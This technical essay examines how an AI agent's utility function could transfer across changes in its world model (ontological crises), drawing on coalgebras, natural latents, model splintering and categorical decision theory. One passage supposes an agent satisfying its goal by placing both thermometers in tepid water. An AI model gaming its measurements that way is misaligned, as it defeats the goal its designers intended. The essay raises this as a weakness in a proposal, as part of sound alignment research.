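The same recipe works for every model the agent can build with the new camera. The agent converts the model to grey, finds each state's behaviour in the old final coalgebra, and gives the state the old utility of that behaviour. Because a natural transformation preserves behavioural equivalence, two states that behave alike in colour also behave alike in grey and get the same utility. The pulled-back utility is therefore invariant for the new functor too, so the transfer theorem still applies to all later colour models.

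Kosoy's rewards also carry over. We can treat an environment that shows colours as one that shows greys by adding the probabilities of red and green after every history. This addition is continuous and preserves averages, so a continuous affine reward on the old instrumental states gives one on the new states.

For sensors, the agent needed a function from new readings to old ones, but for motors it needs one from old commands to new ones, because the converted model has to respond to every old command. An agent that gains a third motor can ignore it, but one that loses its left motor has to replace "left" with one of its remaining commands, and there may be none that works as a substitute.

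De Blanc also leaves open how to handle time steps of different sizes, but a similar conversion works. If the new camera takes two frames in the time the old one took one, the agent can run the new model two steps at a time and turn each pair of frames into one old reading. Homomorphisms between the new models remain homomorphisms after this conversion. However, the agent has to decide how to combine the frames. If it keeps the brighter one, a signal that flashes for one frame counts as shining, but if it keeps the first one, it may miss the flash.

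### Losing colour

Now suppose the agent starts with the colour camera, values the signal only when it is green, and then has to make do with the greyscale one. It needs a natural transformation from $F$ to $G$. These exist, but every one of them just relabels the readings. To see this, apply the transformation to a set with one element, which gives a function $l$ from old readings to new ones. Any state $s$ of any set $S$ is the image of that one element under some map, so by naturality

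$$\alpha_S(o, s) = (l(o), s)$$

There are $3^2 = 9$ such functions. Each gives grey a single colour, so no relabelling can make the signal red at one flash and green at the next. The two sensible functions leave black alone and make the signal either always red or always green when it shines, so the agent either always values it at 0 or always values it at 1.

Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova (2017), in *The Power of Convex Algebras*, recall that a natural transformation reflects equivalence as well as preserving it if it is injective, meaning that it never merges two different one-step behaviours. States that behave alike after such a conversion already did before it. For example, an agent that swaps a Celsius thermometer for a Fahrenheit one of the same precision loses nothing in either direction. The greyscale conversion isn't injective, because it merges red with green.

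The agent with the worse camera can still pursue its goal. If it saw green just before the swap, it can count steps and know that the signal will be green at every fourth one. But states 2 and 4 are equivalent for the greyscale functor, so an invariant utility cannot include the agent's old preference.

If an agent's body determines which differences can count, then breaking its camera would change what it could coherently care about. This is a serious problem, because a person who goes deaf still has reasons to care whether the baby next door is crying. Embodiment gives a non-circular way to choose the interface, but that choice has no particular connection with value.

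### Twelve ways to rewire a corridor

The conversion from colour to grey was a choice. In the terms of *Multiset Bisimulations as a Common Framework for Ordinary and Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), the greyscale functor is a quotient of the colour functor that identifies the one-step behaviours $\alpha$ merges. The agent therefore has to decide which new readings to group together and which old name to give each group.

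Which signals the old interface lumps together depends on how brightness is calculated. Real colour cameras report amounts of red, green and blue, and there are several ways to turn these into a brightness. One standard formula adds 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Pure red then has brightness 0.299 and pure green 0.587, which a good greyscale camera could tell apart. A plain average gives both 0.333, so the old interface separates red signals from green ones under the first formula but not the second.

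If both cameras are available at the same time, an engineer can settle this without considering anyone's values by mounting them side by side and recording what the old one shows. If the old camera has been scrapped, or the new sensor is a radar that responds to entirely different things, there may be no such record.

Matching the new names to the old ones is a separate problem. Suppose de Blanc's agent gets a new sensor with three readings and a new motor with two commands. It knows that the new readings and commands correspond one-to-one to the old ones, but not which corresponds to which. There are $3! \times 2! = 12$ possible relabellings, so the agent could try each one and see whether it turns the new description of its four-cell corridor back into the corridor it remembers.

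The reading "middle" has to keep its meaning because it is the only one that belongs to two cells. The agent can still swap the two end readings, the two moves, both or neither, which gives four relabellings. Swapping only the moves gives a corridor in which a step left from the left end leads to the middle, unlike in the old corridor. Swapping only the end readings fails for the same reason. The two relabellings that preserve the corridor are the identity and the full mirror, which swaps both the end readings and the moves and sends cell $i$ to cell $5 - i$.

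So the structure of the corridor rules out ten of the twelve relabellings, many more than Newman's argument might lead us to expect. Under each of those ten, as with the five-cell corridor, no cell behaves like any old cell. But the two that remain differ on the only thing the agent cares about. Under the identity it still wants the right end, and under the mirror it wants the left end. Arguments from structure support both equally, so they can't settle which end the agent should want.

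The test would work better in a less regular corridor. If the left end were a trap that the agent could never leave, the mirror would put the trap on the right, and only the identity would pass. An agent in a complicated environment might recover the meaning of all its wires in this way. But the test assumes that the agent's new model is an exact copy of the old one. If the new model has five cells, none of the twelve relabellings gives an exact match, and the identity and the mirror tie for the best approximate match.

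An engineer who has seen the wiring knows which of the two is right. This knowledge is about the hardware and involves no value judgement, but the engineer has to supply it, because neither the functor nor the two models contain it.

### Observing everything

Keeping every distinction in the interface would avoid leaving out any that matter, but fewer states would then match.

Suppose the old colour model has the signal cycling through black, red, black and green. Closer inspection shows that the red glass has faded, and the corrected cycle is black, orange, black and green. The agent still wants the signal to be green. Whether it can transfer that goal depends on how much detail the readings include:

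| Readings | Corrected states that match an old one | Is "the signal is green" invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Black, red, orange, green | None | Yes |
| Black, green, any other colour | All four | Yes |
| Black, grey | All four | No |
| None | All four | No |

With the most detailed readings, even the green state has no match, because the signal always reaches orange eventually and the old signal never did. With the two coarsest interfaces, every state has a match, but the agent can't express its goal. Only the second row lets the agent carry its goal over, and whoever picks it must already know that green matters and the exact shade of red doesn't. An inspector looking for faded glass would pick the first row and accept that the corrected signal is unlike anything in the old model.

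The two columns necessarily trade off against each other because removing detail can merge states but never separate them. Adding detail can therefore only enlarge the set of goals the agent can express and shrink the set of states to which it can carry those goals.

The chance that states still match exactly under a new theory can fall quickly as the number of outputs grows. Suppose the agent can get from every state to every other, and each output has an independent 0.95 chance that the new theory leaves its predictions exactly as they were. The chance that the states still match is then about 0.36 with 20 outputs and 0.006 with 100. Behavioural distances allow approximate matches, but then somebody has to decide how far apart outputs such as red and orange are.

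### Variables that every good model contains

The table would be less of a problem if the world itself favoured some level of detail. A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses this possibility. It gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts are functions of another agent's, even though it knows almost nothing about how the other agent thinks.

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model also contains a latent variable, which is a hidden quantity that the model uses to explain what it predicts. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. The theorem uses three conditions:

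- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same probability.
- **Mediation.** Given the latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the latent explains everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** The latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

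A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a **natural latent**. When the first condition holds and Alice's latent satisfies mediation, her latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

In the exact case, suppose Alice's latent is natural. Given any value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these two are always equal, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any mediator Bob might use. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each mediators, because each is constant once its value is known. Alice's latent is therefore a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is what redundancy requires.

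In an ontological crisis, Alice is the agent with its old model and Bob is the same agent with its new one. The function goes from the new latent to the old, as a homomorphism would, so the agent can use it to pull back a utility function defined on the old latent. This requires no search and doesn't depend on the internal structure of the new theory.

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a gas fits de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent well. Any large enough chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the details of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known, so temperature is approximately a natural latent over the chunks. If a later theory makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common, it must contain something that determines the temperature, whether or not it contains atoms.

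The theorem tolerates small errors, which the paper measures in bits of remaining uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

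The result also suggests how much detail is appropriate. A natural latent is a function of every mediator, and every redundant variable is a function of it. It is therefore the smallest variable that explains the link between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the largest that shows up in both. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect different minds to converge on the same concepts. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be hard without already having a short list of likely meanings.

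The theorem answers the presupposition objection better than embodiment does, because it singles out some variables by their role in prediction. But it takes the shared observables as given. In the gas, these are the detailed states of the chunks, which for de Blanc's agent means the movements of atoms, and the crisis arose because the quantum theory has no such movements. The agent could instead use the readings of two thermometers in different corners, since both theories predict those. By redundancy, though, the latent would then be a function of either reading, so the agent would again be valuing a reading, which it could satisfy by putting both thermometers in tepid water.

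The shared predictions are also an assumption, because the agents have to agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$ even if they disagree about other observables. In de Blanc's corridor, the old and new models give different predictions for what happens after a few steps, so the agent has to find a pair of observables whose predictions don't change when it discovers the fifth cell.

The natural latent also depends on which pair of variables somebody picks. Suppose the agent moves along the four-cell corridor by tossing a coin at each step. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the readings of two identical sensors at the same moment, the reading is a natural latent, and "right end" is one of its values. If $X_1$ is the reading now and $X_2$ is the reading 100 steps later, the two are almost independent, so the natural latent is a constant, which can't carry any goal.

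Some pairs have no exact natural latent, such as two fair coins linked so that they agree with probability 0.9. All four combinations can occur, so $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ can hold every time only if both functions are constant. But a constant doesn't explain why the coins tend to agree, so mediation fails. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them, and they expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

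What an agent values also may not be a natural latent. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring and care nothing for a perfect copy. Neither the weight nor the appearance of a ring shows whether it is the original, so that fact fails redundancy over those two, and another agent could explain both without it. The theorem identifies concepts that are safe to build goals on, but it doesn't help an agent whose goals already depend on other concepts.

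### Letting the values choose

The remaining option is to accept that values determine the interface and argue that they should. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) defines states this way. In the paper, an experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions are in the same state if the agent likes them equally. A person therefore sorts objects by whether they are edible when hungry, and by whether they give heat when cold.

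Their simplest example is a gambler with two levers whose goal concerns only the number of wins. Two policies lead to the same state if they yield the same expected number of wins. If both levers pay out equally often, all policies lead to the same state, and the gambler doesn't need to distinguish left from right.

This is harmless when the agent's goal already ranks everything that could happen at its interface, because the states then summarise a complete preference and discard only what it ignores. Such an agent, like AIXI, was never in danger of an ontological crisis. Keeping only the summary is still risky. If the gambler later learns that the left lever gives somebody an electric shock, a record of only the number of wins is no longer enough.

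The observations are also chosen before the goal. Amir and colleagues apply their method to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. They fitted a goal to each rat by weighting large against small amounts, short against long delays, and right against left. In one rat, reaction times were correlated with the resulting states but had no consistent relation to the trial number, which is some evidence that the states capture something about the animal. But the researchers had first drawn up a list of seven observations and three actions. The goal could merge experiences that the list distinguished, but it could not separate experiences that the list treated as the same, such as a sweeter and a less sweet drop.

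In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup argue that if an agent has to construct its states instead of receiving them, it needs a second principle besides reward, one that isn't a means to reward. They propose coherence, which they describe as "a resonant coupling between the agent and the environment". A defender of the coalgebraic argument would want such a principle, since it might determine the agent's states without deciding its values. But the paper only sketches the idea and leaves the full theory for later work.

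Using an agent's values to choose the interface is circular if its utility is defined on hidden states. Suppose that de Blanc's agent has its own utility as its only output, with its two moves labelled as before. The cells of the old corridor then have outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. To make the five-cell corridor a coalgebra of this functor, someone has to assign 0 or 1 to each new cell. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to do this, and choosing one is the same as choosing the new utility function.

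The agent might hope that only one of the 32 assignments makes the new corridor behave like the old one. There is only one such assignment if the new corridor is an exact copy with four cells. A step left leaves the agent in place only at the left end, so any homomorphism must send the left end to the left end. Steps to the right then determine where the other cells go, and of the 16 possible assignments only 0, 0, 0, 1 gives a match.

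With five cells, the same reasoning shows that new cells 1 to 4 must map to the old cells with the same numbers. New cell 5 must also map to old cell 4, because a step right from old cell 4 stays in that cell. But a step left from new cell 5 leads to new cell 4, which maps to old cell 4, while a step left from old cell 4 leads to old cell 3. No homomorphism exists, whatever the new cells show, so all 32 assignments fail. The method recovers the agent's values only when the new model is a copy of the old one.

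## Who supplies the map between models, and does the map settle the utility?

So far the agent has had to work out which new states correspond to which old ones, by finding a homomorphism or fitting an approximate map. Scientists who change theories rarely have to do this. A critic of de Blanc's paper argued in 2013 that almost any evidence strong enough to change a robot's ontology would also suggest how the two ontologies correspond. The critic's example is special relativity, which limited relative velocities to between $-c$ and $c$, where $c$ is the speed of light, but also came with rules for combining velocities and for turning accelerations into velocities.

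This point resolves some earlier problems. An agent that discovers the fifth cell of its corridor by walking there already knows which end is which, so it won't confuse the corridor with its mirror image.

But a new theory can supply more than one map. In Newton's physics, a rocket's velocity is the distance it covers per unit of time, and velocities also add up, so two boosts of $0.5c$ give $c$. In relativity no single quantity does both jobs. The distance covered per unit of time follows the rule

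$$\frac{u + v}{1 + uv/c^2}$$

so two boosts of $0.5c$ give only $0.8c$. The quantity that adds up is the rapidity, $c \operatorname{artanh}(v/c)$, which is $0.549c$ after one boost and $1.099c$ after two. At everyday speeds both are almost equal to the old velocity.

Suppose an agent's utility was proportional to its rocket's velocity, and it can now choose between one certain boost of half the speed of light and a 55% chance of two such boosts. If it maps the old velocity to relativistic velocity, it compares 0.5 with $0.55 \times 0.8 = 0.44$ and takes the certain boost. If it maps the old velocity to rapidity, it compares 0.549 with 0.604 and gambles. The experiments that support relativity support both formulas but don't determine which quantity the agent had wanted. The philosopher Hartry Field made a similar observation in 1973 about the word "mass", which also has two good successors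 in relativity.

### Ten positions become a hundred

The critic's larger objection is that an agent can have the right map and still get the wrong utility from it. Suppose the old model is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number, so the agent wants to reach position 9. The agent's new model divides the same line more finely, into positions 0 to 99. The map $\phi$ drops the last digit, and nobody would dispute that this is the right map.

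The utility $U \circ \phi$ is a step function. It jumps from 8 to 9 between positions 89 and 90 and stays at 9 until the end, so an agent at position 90 has no reason to go further, although it had wanted to reach the far end. The critic compares this to aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely, and suggests that $U'(x) = x/10$ would be closer to what the agent wants.

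To get such a function in general, the critic would give the agent a prior over all possible utility functions. The agent would pick the most probable one in which the new positions that share an old position have that position's utility on average. The critic's example doesn't meet this condition. Under $x/10$, positions 10 to 19 have utilities from 1.0 to 1.9, which average 1.45 instead of 1, and every other group of ten is also 0.45 too high. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without affecting any choice between positions, but it could affect a choice between a position and something off the line. For example, a prize worth 1.2 is less attractive than position 15 before the correction and more attractive after it.

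The prior expresses what the critic calls meta-preferences, which are preferences about what kind of utility function to have. The agent might favour functions that give similar numbers to states one action apart, that respect the symmetries of the new model, or that a short, fast program can compute.

Even the wish for smoothness can be made precise in several ways. Take a smaller line, with old positions 0 and 1 and new positions 0 to 3. All three utilities below satisfy the averaging constraint:

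| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Chance of 3 (otherwise 1) that is as good as staying at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compose with the map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise the sum of the squared steps | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Make all steps equal | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1/2 |

If an agent at position 2 can take a gamble with a 60% chance of reaching position 3, it should accept under the last rule and refuse under the other two. The critic accepts that mathematics won't settle questions like this. If a robot is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another, only its meta-preferences or evidence that the two are interchangeable can make it risk-averse about the new one. The critic concludes that designers have to supply good meta-preferences as well as a good first utility function.

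Another reader defended de Blanc by pointing out that his $\phi$ is probabilistic, so the utility needn't jump. If $\phi$ sends position 13 to old position 1 with probability 0.7 and to old position 2 with probability 0.3, position 13 gets utility 1.3. This works up to position 90, but positions past 90 would need an old position 10, which doesn't exist. The utility can keep rising only if the map stretches the old line over the new one, for example by giving position $x$ the utility $x/11$.

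Any map of this kind has this limit, because an average of old utilities can't exceed the highest or fall below the lowest. An agent that discovers a form of suffering worse than any it had imagined would have to rate it no lower than the worst state of its old model. The critic's averaging rule doesn't have this limit. After the correction, it gives position 99 a utility of 9.45, although the old maximum was 9.

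### Relations instead of functions

Sometimes a new state has no single old counterpart. In his slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong calls this model splintering and treats the ontological crisis as one case of it, in which models of physics splinter. One of his examples is a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia held together, but the person's preferences don't determine which loyalty should win once they conflict.

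Armstrong describes a world model as a triple $(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{E}, Q)$. $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values, such as a temperature that can be any positive number. $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of environments, which are combinations of feature values. $Q$ assigns probabilities to sets of environments, but may leave some of these probabilities undefined. These models are the objects of a category, and the **morphisms**, or arrows, between them are relations. A relation $r$ can link one old environment to several new ones, and several old ones to one new one.

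A relation counts as a morphism only if it respects the probabilities. For every set $A$ of old environments and every set $B$ of new ones,

$$Q_0(A) \le Q_1(r(A)), \qquad Q_1(B) \le Q_0(r^{-1}(B))$$

unless both sides are undefined. Here $r(A)$ contains every new environment linked to a member of $A$, and $r^{-1}(B)$ contains every old environment linked to a member of $B$. If the relation is a function that merges old environments and reaches every new one, the two inequalities together force each new probability to equal the total of the old ones merged into it.

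Armstrong illustrates splintering with two made-up kinds of object, bleggs and rubes. Bleggs are blue, furry, glowing eggs that contain vanadium, and rubes are red, smooth, dark cubes that contain palladium. Then a red, dark, furry egg with vanadium turns up. Suppose the old model gave each kind probability 0.5, and the new one gives bleggs and rubes 0.49 each and the odd egg 0.02. If bleggs stay linked to bleggs and rubes to rubes, there are four ways to treat the egg:

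- Linking it to nothing fails, because its probability of 0.02 would have to be at most 0.
- Linking it only to bleggs fails, because the old probability of rubes, 0.5, exceeds the new one, 0.49.
- Linking it only to rubes fails in the same way for bleggs.
- Linking it to both satisfies every inequality.

An agent that gave bleggs utility 1 and rubes utility 0 now has two candidate utilities for the egg and no rule for choosing between them. If the old probabilities had been 0.51 for bleggs and 0.49 for rubes, linking the egg only to bleggs would also have met the conditions. The conditions depend on how common things are, not on whether the agent cared about the fur or the vanadium.

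Armstrong says that features don't fit well into the formalism's category theory, and that the formalism doesn't integrate "improvements", in which the features and environments stay the same and only $Q$ gets better. For example, if the agent learns only that 60% of the objects are bleggs, the relation that links each kind to itself is no longer a morphism, because 0.6 exceeds the old 0.5. This is a serious gap, since Armstrong thinks that most changes of model consist of a refinement followed by an improvement. He adds that these two problems make transitions between models harder to understand than he wanted.

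### Analogies as arrows

Pivato's categorical decision theory includes arrows that the agent's preferences should respect. Some objects in the category are sources of uncertainty, such as the weather, and others are menus of outcomes. An act is an arrow from a source to a menu. Taking an umbrella, for example, sends rain to "dry" and sunshine to "encumbered". Analogies, symmetries and changes of awareness are also arrows, between sources or between menus.

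The agent ranks the acts for each source and menu. An arrow $\varphi$ from a menu $X$ to a menu $Y$ may belong to the framework only if it preserves tastes. For all acts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with outcomes in $X$,

$$\alpha \succsim \beta \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \varphi \circ \alpha \succsim \varphi \circ \beta$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Arrows between sources have to preserve beliefs in a similar way. If the agent learns to tell light rain from heavy rain, it must rank the acts that ignore this distinction as it did before.

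How much an arrow settles about the new utility depends on its direction. Suppose the map that drops the last digit, taking the hundred new positions to the ten old ones, is an arrow. It sends both 90 and 99 to 9, so the agent must be indifferent between them, and the staircase is the only possible utility, up to scale. An agent that prefers 99 to 90 has to deny that this arrow preserves its preferences. If the arrow instead runs from old to new and sends each position $k$ to $10k$, it fixes the utilities of ten new positions, up to scale, and leaves the other ninety open. The critic who cited relativity spoke of evidence suggesting a map from the old ontology to the new one, the direction that leaves more open.

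Pivato (2025), in *Global subjective expected utility representations*, proves that suitable preferences come from probabilities and utilities that fit together along all the arrows. The agent has to rank lotteries over acts as well as the acts themselves, and its rankings have to satisfy four axioms:

- Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse their order.
- Small changes in the probabilities of a lottery don't cause sudden reversals.
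- An act whose outcome is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Every menu has a best and a worst outcome.

The category also has to contain constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Chains of arrows, followed in either direction, have to connect all the sources. The last condition, which Pivato calls weak directedness, requires in the simplest case that arrows lead from any two menus into a common menu, which may be one of the two. Without it, an agent could respect every arrow and still use different probabilities for the same source, depending on the menu.

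The theorem then gives each source one probability distribution and each menu $X$ a utility function $u_X$. Every arrow $\varphi: X \to Y$ between menus satisfies

$$u_Y(\varphi(x)) = a\, u_X(x) + b$$

for some numbers $a > 0$ and $b$ that depend on the arrow. The probabilities are unique, and each menu's utilities are unique up to a change of scale. Pivato (2025), in *Polyvalent decision theory*, also gives conditions for uniqueness. This means that the agent's rankings determine its utilities. It doesn't mean that the arrows determine them, and an agent in an ontological crisis has no rankings yet for its new model.

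### The employee's twelve months

Pivato's employee, who always wants her performance review as late as possible, shows how little "global" has to mean here. Her scores for the months that each division offers are:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | | | | | |
| Division 2 | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
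| Division 3 | 5 | 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

May and June score 5 and 6 in Division 1 but 1 and 2 in Division 2, so adding 4 to their Division 2 scores gives their Division 1 scores. The cycle in her rankings goes from January up to May, then to September and back to January.

Her utilities form a global system in Pivato's sense, because they fit together along every arrow. But if the only arrows are the inclusions of the shared months in each division's menu, then no arrow leads out of a division's menu, so weak directedness fails and the theorem doesn't apply to her. It applies once Pivato adds arrows that shift everything by four months, so that January in Division 1 corresponds to May in Division 2. These arrows express an analogy between the first month of one window and the first month of another.

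Suppose the firm now merges its divisions, and the employee may choose any month of the year. If all three old menus have taste-preserving arrows into the new one, she can't have any utility function at all. She has to give up at least one arrow, and her choice determines what she wants:

| Menu she gives up | Ranking that the other two force | Best month among those ranked | Months left unranked |
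|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | May up to February | February | March, April |
| Division 2 | September up to June | June | July, August |
| Division 3 | January up to October | October | November, December |

Invariant utilities never conflict like this along homomorphisms, but Pivato's framework allows more kinds of arrow, so there may be no single new utility that fits them all.

Beliefs can clash in the same way. In another of Pivato's examples, a doctor sees patients who may have one of two diseases in each of three organ systems ($a$ or $b$ in the first, $c$ or $d$ in the second, $e$ or $f$ in the third). No patient survives with all three systems affected, so the doctor has beliefs only about single systems and pairs. For each pair of systems, the doctor gives probability 0.8 to the pair being mixed, meaning that the patient has the first-named disease in one system and the second-named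 disease in the other. A model of all three systems together would need $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ mixed pairs on average, but at most two of the three pairs can be mixed, because each system has only two options. So although the doctor's beliefs are consistent wherever they overlap, no joint model contains them all.

### When one outcome splits into two

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, asks how an agent's utilities should change when it describes outcomes more finely or notices new ones. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a rational agent's choices among acts reveal its probabilities and utilities if its lists of states and outcomes stay fixed. Dietrich lets both lists change with the context and adapts Savage's axioms accordingly.

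He proves that an agent satisfies the adapted axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility in every context and revises its utilities and probabilities by three rules. First, it may change the utilities of preserved outcomes only by an increasing affine transformation, which multiplies them all by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each. This preserves every choice among those outcomes, including choices between gambles. Second, it may change the probabilities of preserved events only in proportion to one another. Third, enough probabilities, such as those of coin tosses, must never change.

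Dietrich uses intervals of numbers to show how an agent could break the rule for utilities. The agent lists the intervals it can distinguish from lowest to highest and gives them utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose it starts with four intervals, A, B, C and D, and then splits B into two. The utilities of A, C and D change from 1, 3 and 4 to 1, 4 and 5. Before the split, a gamble with a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of A was worth $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.1$, so the agent preferred it to getting C for certain, which was worth 3. After the split, the gamble is worth 3.8 and C is worth 4, so the agent prefers C. Dietrich's rule doesn't allow a distinction within B to change the agent's preferences among gambles on A, C and D.

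The rule says nothing about the two halves of B, so it doesn't help with the utilities that an agent in a crisis is missing. He also considers a stricter agent, whose coarse outcomes have the expected utility of the finer ones they contain. If such an agent gave "rich" utility 6 and thinks that three quarters of the outcomes that make it rich would make it only moderately so, the utilities of the two parts must satisfy

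$$0.75\, u(\text{moderately rich}) + 0.25\, u(\text{very rich}) = 6$$

This is the critic's averaging constraint with probabilities as weights. Utilities of 5 and 9 satisfy it, as do 6 and 6. So do 7 and 3, which would mean the agent prefers moderate wealth. Dietrich doubts that the stricter agent is realistic, because it evaluates its coarse outcomes as if it had the finer distinctions it lacks.

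His framework also assumes an underlying set of objective outcomes that each of the agent's descriptions groups in some way. This assumption fits the hundred positions on the line, but it less clearly fits the move from classical to quantum physics, because a classical arrangement of atoms is not just a group of quantum states.

### Which arrows make two theories the same?

Philosophers of physics face a related question about arrows when they ask whether two theories are the same theory in different words. One proposal turns each theory into a category. Its objects are the theory's models, which here means the situations the theory allows, and its arrows are the maps that preserve what is real according to the theory. The theories count as equivalent if their categories are equivalent. That requires a translation from the first category to the second that sends models to models and arrows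 to arrows. The arrows between any two models must correspond one-to-one with the arrows between their translations, and every model of the second theory must be isomorphic to the translation of some model of the first.

James Weatherall applied this test to electromagnetism and gravitation in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2016). Physicists can describe an electromagnetic field directly, or through a potential from which they calculate the field, and many potentials give the same field. As a simple case, suppose one theory of a battery gives the voltages of both terminals, such as (0, 9) or (100, 109), and another gives only the difference, which is 9 for both pairs. If every arrow in the first theory has to preserve the voltages exactly, there is no arrow from (0, 9) to (100, 109). But both pairs translate to the same model,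 which has an arrow to itself, so the theories aren't equivalent. If adding a constant to both voltages also counts as an arrow, there is exactly one arrow from (0, 9) to (100, 109), and the theories are equivalent.

Both cases have the same models but different arrows. Physicists usually admit the extra arrows because no measurement on the battery alone depends on the constant. An agent that wants the first terminal to be at exactly 0 volts would have to reject them, because its utility changes along the arrow from (0, 9) to (100, 109). If it accepts the theory of differences as its new model, it loses this goal, just as the agent that wanted the universe to be at absolute rest lost its goal.

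Even once the arrows are chosen, an equivalence of categories may preserve little of a theory's content. In *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be* (2012), Hans Halvorson used a pair of theories to argue that a theory is more than its collection of models. He and Thomas Barrett later showed that their categories of models are equivalent. Both theories can be pictured as describing an infinite row of switches, numbered from 0. In the first, each switch can be on or off regardless of the others. In the second, if switch 0 is on, then all the switches are on. The theories differ in content because the second contains a statement that fixes the state of every switch, "switch 0 is on", and the first contains no such statement.

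But in both theories an arrow has to preserve the position of every switch, so there are no arrows between different patterns. Both theories allow as many patterns as there are real numbers. Any one-to-one pairing of one theory's patterns with the other's is therefore an equivalence of categories. An agent that wanted all the switches on could carry its utility along such a pairing and end up wanting them all off. Newman's objection to Russell applies here almost unchanged.

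In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2021), Weatherall argues that the category of a theory's models probably doesn't capture all of the theory's structure. His 2016 test already required an equivalence of categories that also preserves the theories' empirical content. If anyone can look at the switches, that second requirement rules out every pairing, because the first theory allows switch 0 to be on while switch 1 is off, and the second has no pattern that looks like that.
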